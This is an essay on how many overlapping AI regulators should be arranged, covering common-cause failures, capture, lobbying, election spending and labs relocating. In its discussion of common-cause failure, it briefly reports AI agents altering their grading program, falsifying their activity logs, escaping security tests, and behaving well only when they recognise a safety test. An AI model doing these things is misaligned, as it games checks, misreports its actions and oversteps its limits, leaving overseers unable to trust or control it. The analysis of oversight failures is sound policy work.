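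METR accepts donations but no payment for its assessments. However, the labs give it access and let it use their models for free, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In May, METR (2026) nevertheless found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed. METR has no power to act on its findings.

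### One blind spot for everybody

METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. This spreads scarce expertise, but a mistake at METR could mislead both bodies. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several safeguards fail together.

To see how much it matters, suppose that a shared fault blinds every regulator with probability c. If there is no such fault, each one misses a violation independently with probability q. The chance that n regulators all miss it is

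c + (1 − c)qⁿ

With c at 0.2 and q at 0.25, a single regulator still misses 40% of violations, as before. But additional regulators now help much less:

| Number of regulators | All miss, without a shared fault | All miss, with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 25% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 20% |

With the shared fault, three regulators all miss a violation more than three times as often as Landau's arithmetic predicts. Adding more regulators can't bring the chance that they all miss it below 20%, but halving the chance of a shared fault would reduce it to about 11% with only three. Nobody has measured c for AI oversight, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. They suggest that a new source of information can help more than several new regulators.

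Independent checks are most likely to fail together when they all rely on a lab's own account of events. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, any number of outsiders relying on OpenAI's understanding would all have been wrong.

Regulators can also get the same false information from the models themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Five regulators who read the same false log are all relying on one source. Similarly, a model that recognises a standard safety test and behaves well during it will mislead everyone who uses that test.

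Links between organisations can expose a fault as well as spread it. OpenAI's disclosure of its incident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Anthropic found three break-ins, and later a fourth, that it had not noticed before.

### What it costs to give everyone a veto

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose that each of three independent regulators can block a release, and each wrongly blocks a safe one 10% of the time. The probability that at least one of them blocks it is

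1 − 0.9³ = 0.271

The lab would have to hold back more than a quarter of its safe releases. With ten regulators, the figure would be 65%.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared organisations in which every reviewer must approve a project with organisations in which one approval is enough. Requiring everyone's approval keeps out more bad projects but also more good ones. Applied to three independent regulators, each of whom misses 40% of unsafe releases and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, the choice of rule has a large effect:

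| Rule | Unsafe releases that get through | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 40% | 10% |
| Any of the three can block | 6.4% | 27% |
| Two of the three must agree to block | 35% | 2.8% |
| One approval out of three is enough | 78% | 0.1% |

The last three rows of the table each have three regulators, but they include both the safest system, which lets through 6% of unsafe releases, and the most dangerous, which lets through 78%. Three regulators are much worse than one if the lab needs only the most lenient of them to agree.

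Which rule is better depends on what the mistakes cost. With two reviewers, the rules "both must approve" and "either may approve" give different results only when the reviewers disagree. If each reviewer approves a given kind of release with probability p, they disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). Let g be the share of releases that are safe, G the gain from a safe release and L the loss from an unsafe one. If the reviewers approve 90% of safe releases and 40% of unsafe ones, requiring both approvals is better when

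(1 − g) × L × 0.4 × 0.6 > g × G × 0.9 × 0.1

If nine out of ten releases are safe, this holds when the harm from an unsafe release is more than about 3.4 times the benefit of a safe one. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon easily passes that threshold. A routine update to a customer service chatbot probably doesn't, and giving every authority a veto over it would mainly cause delays.

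### More guards, less security

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, identifies several ways in which extra guards can make nuclear sites less safe.

Adding guards raises the chance that at least one is corrupt. If each guard has a 1% chance of being corrupt, a group of ten has nearly a 10% chance of including one who is. This is another common-cause failure, because an insider can disable the safeguards that the honest guards rely on. AI labs face a similar problem with evaluators. Reuters reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and broad access to its internal systems. Giving ten organisations the same access would catch more mistakes, but it would also give spies more organisations to infiltrate. Anthropic withholds customer data and details of its models' architecture even from METR, which reduces the damage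 a leak could do but also restricts what METR can check.

Regulators may also make less effort when they know that others are checking. If each of three regulators relaxes until it misses 74% of violations instead of 40%, the three together do no better than one careful regulator. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose their own effort and may disagree with the politicians who set them up. In the model, extra agencies help when none shares the politicians' aims. But if one agency already wants to do the job well, the others may leave the work to it, and several agencies can then achieve less than one. A country that already has a committed AI regulator should therefore be careful about adding a second with the same task.

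Sagan's remaining objection is that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. The joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, and engineers expected the second to hold if the first failed. This helped reassure managers that they could launch *Challenger* in unusually cold weather in January 1986. The cold affected both seals, hot gas escaped, and the seven astronauts died. In the example with a shared fault, three regulators reduce the share of missed violations from 40% to 21%. If a lab took about 1.9 times as many risks because it felt safer, that would cancel out the improvement.

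There are already signs of this attitude in AI. According to Reuters, the companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. That may be justified if the evaluators find problems and the labs fix them. But a lab that uses their presence as a reason to keep up its speed has used up the safety margin before anyone knows how large it is.

Another objection is that overlap blurs responsibility. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* cites the political scientist Herman Finer, who argued in 1941 that democratic government depends on clear lines of command. When five bodies could have stopped a release, each can blame the other four. Overlap can still be useful, but this is a reason to record in advance what each body must check.

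### From a warning to a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. They argue that in AI, different people hold each of these and nothing connects them. Labs build the systems and make the decisions, evaluators check and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Adding evaluators improves the checking but does not connect it to the authority to stop a system.

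They would close the gap with a supervisor inside each lab. The labs would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no lab paid its own supervisor directly. A concern would go to a named senior person in the lab, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit for each step. If the lab did not resolve it, the supervisor could block a few listed actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
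- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed test environment.

The first of these powers goes beyond the AI Act. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with contracts and turn to legislation later. They point out that banking supervision in New York started the same way. Before the United States had a central bank, the city's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members and could suspend or expel them.

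Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a lab can walk away from a contract just when stopping would be most expensive. A lab that signed alone would also fall behind competitors that hadn't signed. They therefore suggest that the power to stop should take effect only after a set number of labs have joined, as with a treaty. That brings back the delay that having many independent regulators was supposed to avoid. In the end they want legislation, with licences and penalties.

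Regulators may also have the power to stop something and not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Another evaluator would have added one more warning to those the regulator already had. Redundancy would have been most valuable in the power to intervene, because a second authority with that power might have acted.

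Rosenbacke and colleagues also want customers and investors to put pressure on labs. Without anyone's permission, a hospital can refuse to buy from a lab that won't say who can stop its models, and a pension fund can refuse to invest in it. But one hospital's refusal costs the lab almost nothing, so the pressure depends on how many others join in. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, which gives them a commercial interest in part of the plan.

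### Competing private overseers

Ball proposes a different way to have many overseers, in which a government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and audit labs once a year. If a lab chose one of these organisations and passed its audit, nobody could sue the lab for ordinary negligence when a customer misused its model. The protection would not cover a lab that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Nor would it cover harm from the lab's own use of a model, so the victims of the 2026 break-ins could still sue. A federal bill would license similar auditors, which it calls independent verification organisations.

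Ball wants several overseers because he thinks a single regulator tends to make its rules longer and more expensive over time. Competing overseers could try different methods, including AI tools that monitor a lab continuously, and some could specialise in areas such as open models or robotics. He also prefers to regulate the company instead of each model, so that an overseer could look at unreleased models and internal procedures, which the AI Act may not fully reach.

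The main weakness is that labs choose their own overseer, so one approval is enough, as under the last rule in the table above. If each of three overseers would wrongly pass an unsafe lab 40% of the time, the chance that at least one would pass it is 78%. A lab that learned which overseer was lenient could hire that one, and an overseer that depended on fees would have a reason to be lenient.

Ball would make it risky for labs to choose a lenient overseer. If the commission finds that an overseer has been negligent, it can revoke the overseer's licence, and every lab that the overseer certified loses its protection. A careful lab would therefore avoid an overseer known for passing careless labs. The commission would also audit overseers regularly, so it could find negligence before a disaster happened.

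This might work in a market with hundreds of companies, where losing one overseer affects a small share of them. But there are only four leading labs, and one overseer could easily certify two or three of them. A commission might hesitate to revoke that overseer's licence, because doing so would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including labs that had done nothing wrong. Ball himself calls revocation a blunt instrument and would keep it for serious misconduct. The labs could reasonably expect smaller failures to go unpunished.

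The proposal also takes away one check to add another. Ball distrusts lawsuits because judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI and their decisions are hard to predict. But a lawsuit can reveal information that an audit misses, because an injured person brings evidence from outside the lab and a court can force the lab to hand over documents it never showed its auditor. Ball's plan would remove this second source of information in most cases of misuse, unless the victim could plausibly claim gross negligence or worse. Ball also considers giving certified labs only a presumption of reasonable care, which would keep more of the overlap, but he expects that some labs would then decline to take part.

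### When an extra regulator is a real backup

An extra regulator is a backup only if it covers the same conduct as the others, gets its information separately and can act without their permission. Italy's competition authority met these conditions within Italy, as long as the Commission left the case to it. METR gets much of its information directly from a lab's systems, but it can't act on what it finds. A court can act alone and demand documents, but it usually does so only after the harm has happened.

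Regulators are beginning to provide real backup for one another over the release of finished frontier models. The US government has restricted models under its export controls, and the Commission can keep a model off the EU market. Each can require a lab to comply without asking the other, and American officials have identified dangerous capabilities for themselves. The backup is partial because, if Washington lets a dangerous model through, the Commission can protect only Europe.

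Nothing comparable exists for a training run. Evaluators can monitor a run and warn about it, and a court might in principle issue an injunction if somebody with a valid claim learned of the danger in time. But no regulator, American or European, has a tested power to halt a run. Somebody would have to create that power before a second regulator could serve as a backup.

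## Lobbying and capture with one rule-maker or with many

If an official gets the power to halt a training run, the labs will have a strong reason to win that official over. A lab that succeeds doesn't need to change the law, because it can count on the official not to use that power.

### How a regulator comes to serve the industry

Capture can begin when a regulator depends on a lab for information, and it rarely requires a bribe. The regulator needs to know what a model can do and how the lab works, and the lab knows both best. Even outside evaluators depend on data from the labs. An official who hears mostly from companies will tend to see problems the way they do, even if everyone is honest.

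Regulators also need staff, and people who can judge a frontier model can earn far more at a lab. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that AI researchers could serve "temporary tours of duty" in government. This would bring in expertise quickly, but a researcher who plans to return to a lab has a reason not to anger it. Officials also move to labs. The head of OpenAI's national security strategy work used to be deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such a move can be proper and still give a company someone who knows how a department makes decisions.

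Companies help draft the rules. A lab can publicly support a law and still gain a lot from a convenient definition or deadline in the text. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study AI regulation as a game between companies and governments, think the French lab Mistral partly succeeded in pushing EU regulators towards its private interests. Mistral lobbied against strict duties for general-purpose models in 2023, and France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation, but the final AI Act kept binding duties.

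Election spending influences regulators indirectly. Lawmakers set a regulator's budget and powers, so a company can weaken the regulator by helping to elect friendly lawmakers or by frightening the others.

The small number of labs makes lobbying and capture easier. Frazier (2026) argues in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that officials and company leaders are more likely to protect one another's interests in a concentrated market. Each of the four leading labs gains enough from a favourable rule to pay for its own lobbying, while each member of the public gains only a little from a strict one.

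### One target or many

Cihon and colleagues see a risk of capture in both structures. A central institution gives lobbyists a single target, which may make capture cheaper, and a company that succeeds there doesn't need to lobby anywhere else. As an example, they cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. With many institutions, lobbyists have more people to persuade, but powerful companies can afford to send representatives to every forum and smaller groups can't.

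Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, so the evidence is indirect. Extra regulators make capture harder if each can block a release, but easier if a lab needs only one approval.

### One Irish office for most of Europe

The EU's privacy law is a test of what happens when companies can focus their lobbying on one regulator. The authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest cases on behalf of the whole EU. Ireland also gets a lot of jobs and tax revenue from these companies.

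Lancieri and colleagues state as fact that technology companies captured the Irish regulator to prevent enforcement, but they give no evidence for it in their article. Some of the regulator's decisions do look lenient. In 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. Other countries' authorities objected, and the board on which they all sit made the Irish regulator recalculate the fine, which ended up at €225 million. In 2023 the Irish regulator wanted to order Meta to stop sending Europeans' Facebook data to the United States, but not to fine it. The board insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion. In 2025 Ireland's government appointed a former Meta lobbyist, Niamh Sweeney, as one of the regulator's three commissioners.

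The regulator has a serious defence. By January 2025 it had imposed about €3.5 billion in fines, more than half of all fines under the privacy law, according to the law firm DLA Piper. It argues that its decisions have to survive appeals from companies with excellent lawyers, which takes slow, careful work. In the Facebook case, it thought the order to stop the transfers was enough and that adding a fine would be disproportionate. Regulators can disagree about that without any of them being corrupt. But some of its largest fines would have been smaller if other authorities had not overruled it.

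Caution and overwork explain the record about as well as capture does. Either way, relying on one lead office did less damage than it might have because the other regulators could correct it. They could do little about delay, though, since they normally have to wait for the lead authority's draft before they can object. For AI, this suggests that a lead regulator needs deadlines, and that other regulators should be able to take over a case when it misses them.

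### What the labs spend on lobbying

In the United States, the AI labs still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing fast. Anthropic spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to a Financial Times analysis of federal disclosures cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that both then set quarterly records between July and September, when Anthropic spent $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million. By comparison, Google often spends more than $3 million in a quarter.

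Anthropic's disclosures for that quarter list export controls, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres, among other subjects. OpenAI's list includes safety oversight, copyright and protection from antitrust law when labs share information. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six companies, including both labs, in the first quarter of the year, or more than one for every two members of Congress. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that spending doesn't prove influence. A disclosure that names a bill also doesn't show which parts of it the company supported.

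These sums are tiny for companies of this size. If Anthropic matched its record quarter of lobbying spending every quarter in each of the 50 states, it would spend $420 million a year, about half of 1% of what it raised on the stock market in November. Few public-interest groups could pay for even one state at that rate. Meta has already gone beyond Washington. In February it planned to put $65 million into two groups that spend on state elections, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The added expense of lobbying many rule-makers therefore won't protect the public by itself.

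Companies still behave as though many rule-makers are a problem for them. In May, policy analysts described a growing effort by large technology firms to get Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)). The firms may just want to avoid the cost of complying with different laws, which is a legitimate concern. But they would have less reason to push for a single standard if fifty state legislatures were as easy to win over as Congress.

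### The 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms. The figures in the table are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the vote:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
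| Known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker's narrower count of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the networks. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that a nonprofit in the Public First network had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but this condition can't stop the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on its other work and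 other donors' money on campaigns.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to the network.

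The networks' success rates are weak evidence of their influence, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million backing the losing candidate in a competitive Senate race in South Carolina. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

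Money may be more useful for blocking a law than for winning an election. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the vote that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Its donors therefore need only 41 reluctant senators to stop a federal safety law. The same rule makes it hard for them to pass a law that overrides the states, so existing state laws stay in force while Congress is deadlocked. This is the best practical argument for more than one rule-maker, because the labs' opponents can win in a state when they can't in Washington.

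The pro-regulation side's money is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Much of it comes from one lab, Anthropic, and could disappear if that lab's interests changed. Both networks also spent less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the election and whose company runs one of the four leading labs. He had many political aims besides AI, but lawmakers who regulate his lab will know how much he can spend.

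### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026. It begins with a principle that few critics of the labs would dispute, that democratic governments must decide the rules and the pace of AI, and companies must not decide them alone. It then accepts several duties for frontier labs:

- to evaluate models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and AI that improves itself, and explain why any remaining risk is acceptable;
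- to publish safety frameworks and reports, with trade secrets removed;
- to hire an independent auditor every year;
- to report serious incidents, secure model weights and protect whistleblowers.

OpenAI also accepts "enforceable consequences" for labs that break the rules, and it opposes blanket protection from liability. Its position is less generous to labs than Ball's plan, which would shield certified labs from most negligence claims over misuse.

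The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that tests models, would have the main government role. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. But CAISI could only recommend changes. OpenAI rules out a power "to approve or block deployments", so the lab would make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the lab could release the model without penalty.

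The deadline makes CAISI's budget very important, because a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could lobby for a small budget and wait for the deadline to pass. OpenAI instead asks for permanent legal status, more money and competitive salaries for CAISI, but Congress could adopt the deadline without the money.

OpenAI's proposed duty to report incidents also has a gap, because it covers only incidents involving "deployed models" and theft of or unauthorised access to the weights. The 2026 break-ins happened when models escaped from security tests, so a lab could argue that it had no duty to report them. OpenAI published the blueprint before it understood the wider significance of its own agents' behaviour. But the blueprint does propose regular outside assessments of how labs use powerful models internally, which might uncover some such incidents.

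OpenAI praises California, New York and Illinois for developing similar rules that Congress can copy, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". It wants Congress to then displace state laws that address the same frontier risks, while states keep control of subjects such as child protection, energy and AI education. OpenAI calls the existing state rules a foundation for federal law and wants Congress to go beyond them. But the federal rules would in effect be a ceiling, so a state that later found them too weak could not add stricter ones on frontier safety.

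The blueprint would give outsiders more information about labs and impose duties on labs that Congress could strengthen. It would not let anyone outside a lab stop a release or a training run, and it would remove the states as a backup if the federal regulator failed. On 20 October OpenAI told California's governor that it supported a requirement for "effective shutdown controls" as well as yearly audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. Neither that requirement nor Anthropic's rule against resisting shutdown specifies who can order a shutdown.

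OpenAI prefers purely federal regulation, while Anthropic has supported the stricter state laws in New York and California (Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026)). This disagreement makes it harder for the industry to act together to capture a regulator. It offers less protection when the labs agree, and Lancieri and colleagues fear that countries will eventually harmonise their rules around what companies want.

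### How a weak rule can be worse than none

Lobbyists who can't prevent a law may settle for a weak one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak safety rule does harm.

The players are a lab that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. The lab first raises the model's safety to a level β₀. The specialist then raises it further, to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If the lab gets a share δ, the profits are

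lab: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ are the companies' costs. Because the costs are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The results under three different rules are:

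| Rule | Lab's safety level | Final safety | Lab's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Lab must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, a lab that did no safety work would end up with a poor product, because the specialist would add only 0.25. With a minimum of 0.4, the lab can do no safety work and rely on the law to make the specialist reach 0.4. The lab loses a little revenue but saves the whole cost of its own safety work. The product ends up less safe than it was without the rule, and the specialist pays for nearly all the safety work.

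In this example, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because the lab still earns more by doing its share. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Above 0.5 the rule can't backfire, because it requires more safety than the companies would have provided without it. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule for the specialist backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets part of it.

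The third rule doubles safety and raises both companies' profits. Each company benefits from the other's safety work, so both would like to promise to do more. But once the lab has invested, the specialist earns more by breaking its promise, and the lab knows this. A legal minimum for both companies makes the promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies sincerely ask for regulation.

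The result depends on customers paying for safety. They may pay for a safer diagnostic tool if it makes fewer mistakes, but probably not for precautions against a rare catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. The model also leaves out the pressure to release before a competitor, because it has only one lab, and its regulator always enforces the rule.

Even so, the model matters for the choice between one regulator and many. The professional bodies and insurers in the Cosmos Institute's proposal would mostly regulate how people use AI. If their standards were weak and nobody regulated the labs, the labs could leave more of the safety work to hospitals and software companies. The lab in the example also earns slightly more under the weak rule than under no rule, so it would have a reason to lobby for the weak one. Local regulators of AI's users therefore work better alongside a rule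 for the labs themselves. OpenAI's blueprint avoids this mistake because it places its duties on labs.

### When the state wants the power for itself

Strict regulation raises the opposite worry, that a government strong enough to control the labs would use their technology for its own ends. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon made this a practical question.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later insisted on the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all its restrictions except the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label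 governments had mostly used for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in work for the department.

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws for its designations of Anthropic, and the courts reached opposite conclusions, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the designation made under a law that covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She held that a company that openly enforces its contract terms is not an adversary, and that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The law behind that designation also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority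 decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if the motive is good.

The government argues that an army can't easily rely on a tool whose maker may decide it shouldn't work. The appeals court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but found the Pentagon's fear reasonable (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and managing battlefields, and asked who supplies the department "besides weapons developers" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Amodei accepts that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He has said his exceptions concern broad categories of use, and that today's AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons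 (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*).

But the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The designation also affected Anthropic's business with other defence contractors. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons, so the department seems able to accept such limits, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts may differ in who interprets them. The dissenting appeals judge warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. The National Law Review points out that the ruling could even cover a software company that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

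The ban does not cover the whole federal government, and the case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings in the government's favor three times since 2018.

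Independent courts gave Anthropic two chances to challenge the government, but the Pentagon had two laws it could use against the company and needed only one to hold up in court. Overlapping powers help whichever side needs only one win, so a government with several ways to punish a company is harder to restrain.

The reply to this fear is that somebody has to decide, and elected governments, unlike labs, answer to voters. Americans can vote out a president who misuses AI, but not the founders who control 50.1% of the votes on general matters at Anthropic. Voters used that power in November 2026, when dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. By then, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

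This is a good argument for giving public authorities the final say, but a weaker one for giving it to a single department. Elections come years apart and are decided on many issues, and voters can't judge military uses of AI that are kept secret. Mass surveillance could also weaken the opposition that makes elections meaningful. Accountability between elections depends on courts and legislatures that can overrule the department.

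Congress could settle the underlying disagreement by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The limits would bind the Pentagon whichever lab it bought from, and the final decision would not rest with Anthropic or Hegseth. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

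## Relocation to weak jurisdictions and the pull of large markets

Limits that Congress wrote into law would bind American labs, but not a lab in another country that sells nothing to Americans. Polycentric governance faces the same problem worldwide. If a single unrestrained lab can cause a global disaster, everyone else's safety depends on the country with the weakest rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

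### One lab is enough

Suppose five labs work in five countries, and each country's regulator has a 90% chance of keeping its own lab to safe conduct. If the regulators succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five labs behave safely is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

Each regulator does well, but at least one of the five labs is still unrestrained about four times out of ten. To have a 99% chance of restraining all of them, the regulators would each have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

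Landau's arithmetic doesn't help here, because each regulator has a lab to itself and no backup. The arrangement of the regulators matters a great deal:

| Arrangement | Chance of restraining all five labs |
|---|---|
| One regulator per lab, each 90% reliable | 59% |
| Two independent regulators per lab, each 90% reliable | 95% |
| One regulator per lab, 99% reliable for four labs and 50% for the fifth | 48% |

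*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "weakest link" problem and compares it to disease control, where an outbreak in one country can spread to all the others. The paper argues that some parts of AI safety work differently. For example, a breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended has to happen only once for everyone to be able to use it.

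The argument is also exaggerated if an unrestrained lab might cause a disaster but isn't certain to. Say each of five unrestrained labs independently has a 10% chance of causing one. Restraining four of them would cut the chance of at least one disaster from 41% to 10%, unless the fifth becomes more reckless or takes over the work that the others gave up. But a 10% chance of a global disaster is still far too high.

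The objection applies to harms that cross borders without anybody's permission, such as a cyberattack that spreads by itself, help with a biological weapon, or a model that escapes its developer's control. It doesn't apply to a biased hiring tool or a faulty diagnostic program, which a country can ban at home.

A national regulator can only partly limit some harms. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer's choices in training determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, but people can then produce them wherever the model is available. When Grok, the chatbot from Musk's lab, generated such images, Indonesia banned it, Britain's media regulator demanded answers and California's attorney general invoked state law. As Geopolitical Monitor complains, none of them could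 compel action outside its own jurisdiction. Each could still make the chatbot harder to use at home, but could do less about a model that attacks its computers from abroad.

### How a lab can escape a strict rule

A lab could move its training to a country with weaker rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". There is no well-documented case of a frontier lab doing this to avoid a safety rule. This is only weak evidence that labs would stay, because hardly any safety rules have applied to training so far.

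Chinese companies are the nearest precedent, though they were avoiding American export controls. When the United States stopped them from buying the best AI chips, they could rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told investingLive (2026) that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries had also very likely bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips at scale without a licence. Computing work can evidently move across a border quickly if somebody has already built the data centre. But moving the work doesn't help a lab escape rules about sales, such as the AI Act, which applies to any lab that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

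A lab can escape a rule about sales by withholding the product. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not let people or companies based in the EU use the models directly, though Europeans could still use other companies' products built on them. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launches in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Apple blamed an EU competition law, so its delay is weak evidence of how labs respond to safety rules. Withholding a model protects Europeans from its defects as a product but not from a worldwide accident, since the lab has still built the model.

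A lab can also offer a different version in the strict market. Meta did so when it exempted Italian phone numbers from its ban on rival chatbots. After the Grok scandal, X announced that it would block some images of real people only in places where they were illegal. But it also announced that it would stop users worldwide from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. No lab is publicly known to sell a frontier model outside Europe without its protections against catastrophic misuse.

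Finally, once a lab publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority ordered the Chinese lab DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could still download them and run the model elsewhere. The order mostly achieved its aim of protecting privacy, because running a private copy avoids sending data to DeepSeek, but an order meant to keep people from using a dangerous model would have failed.

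### What a lab will do to keep a large market

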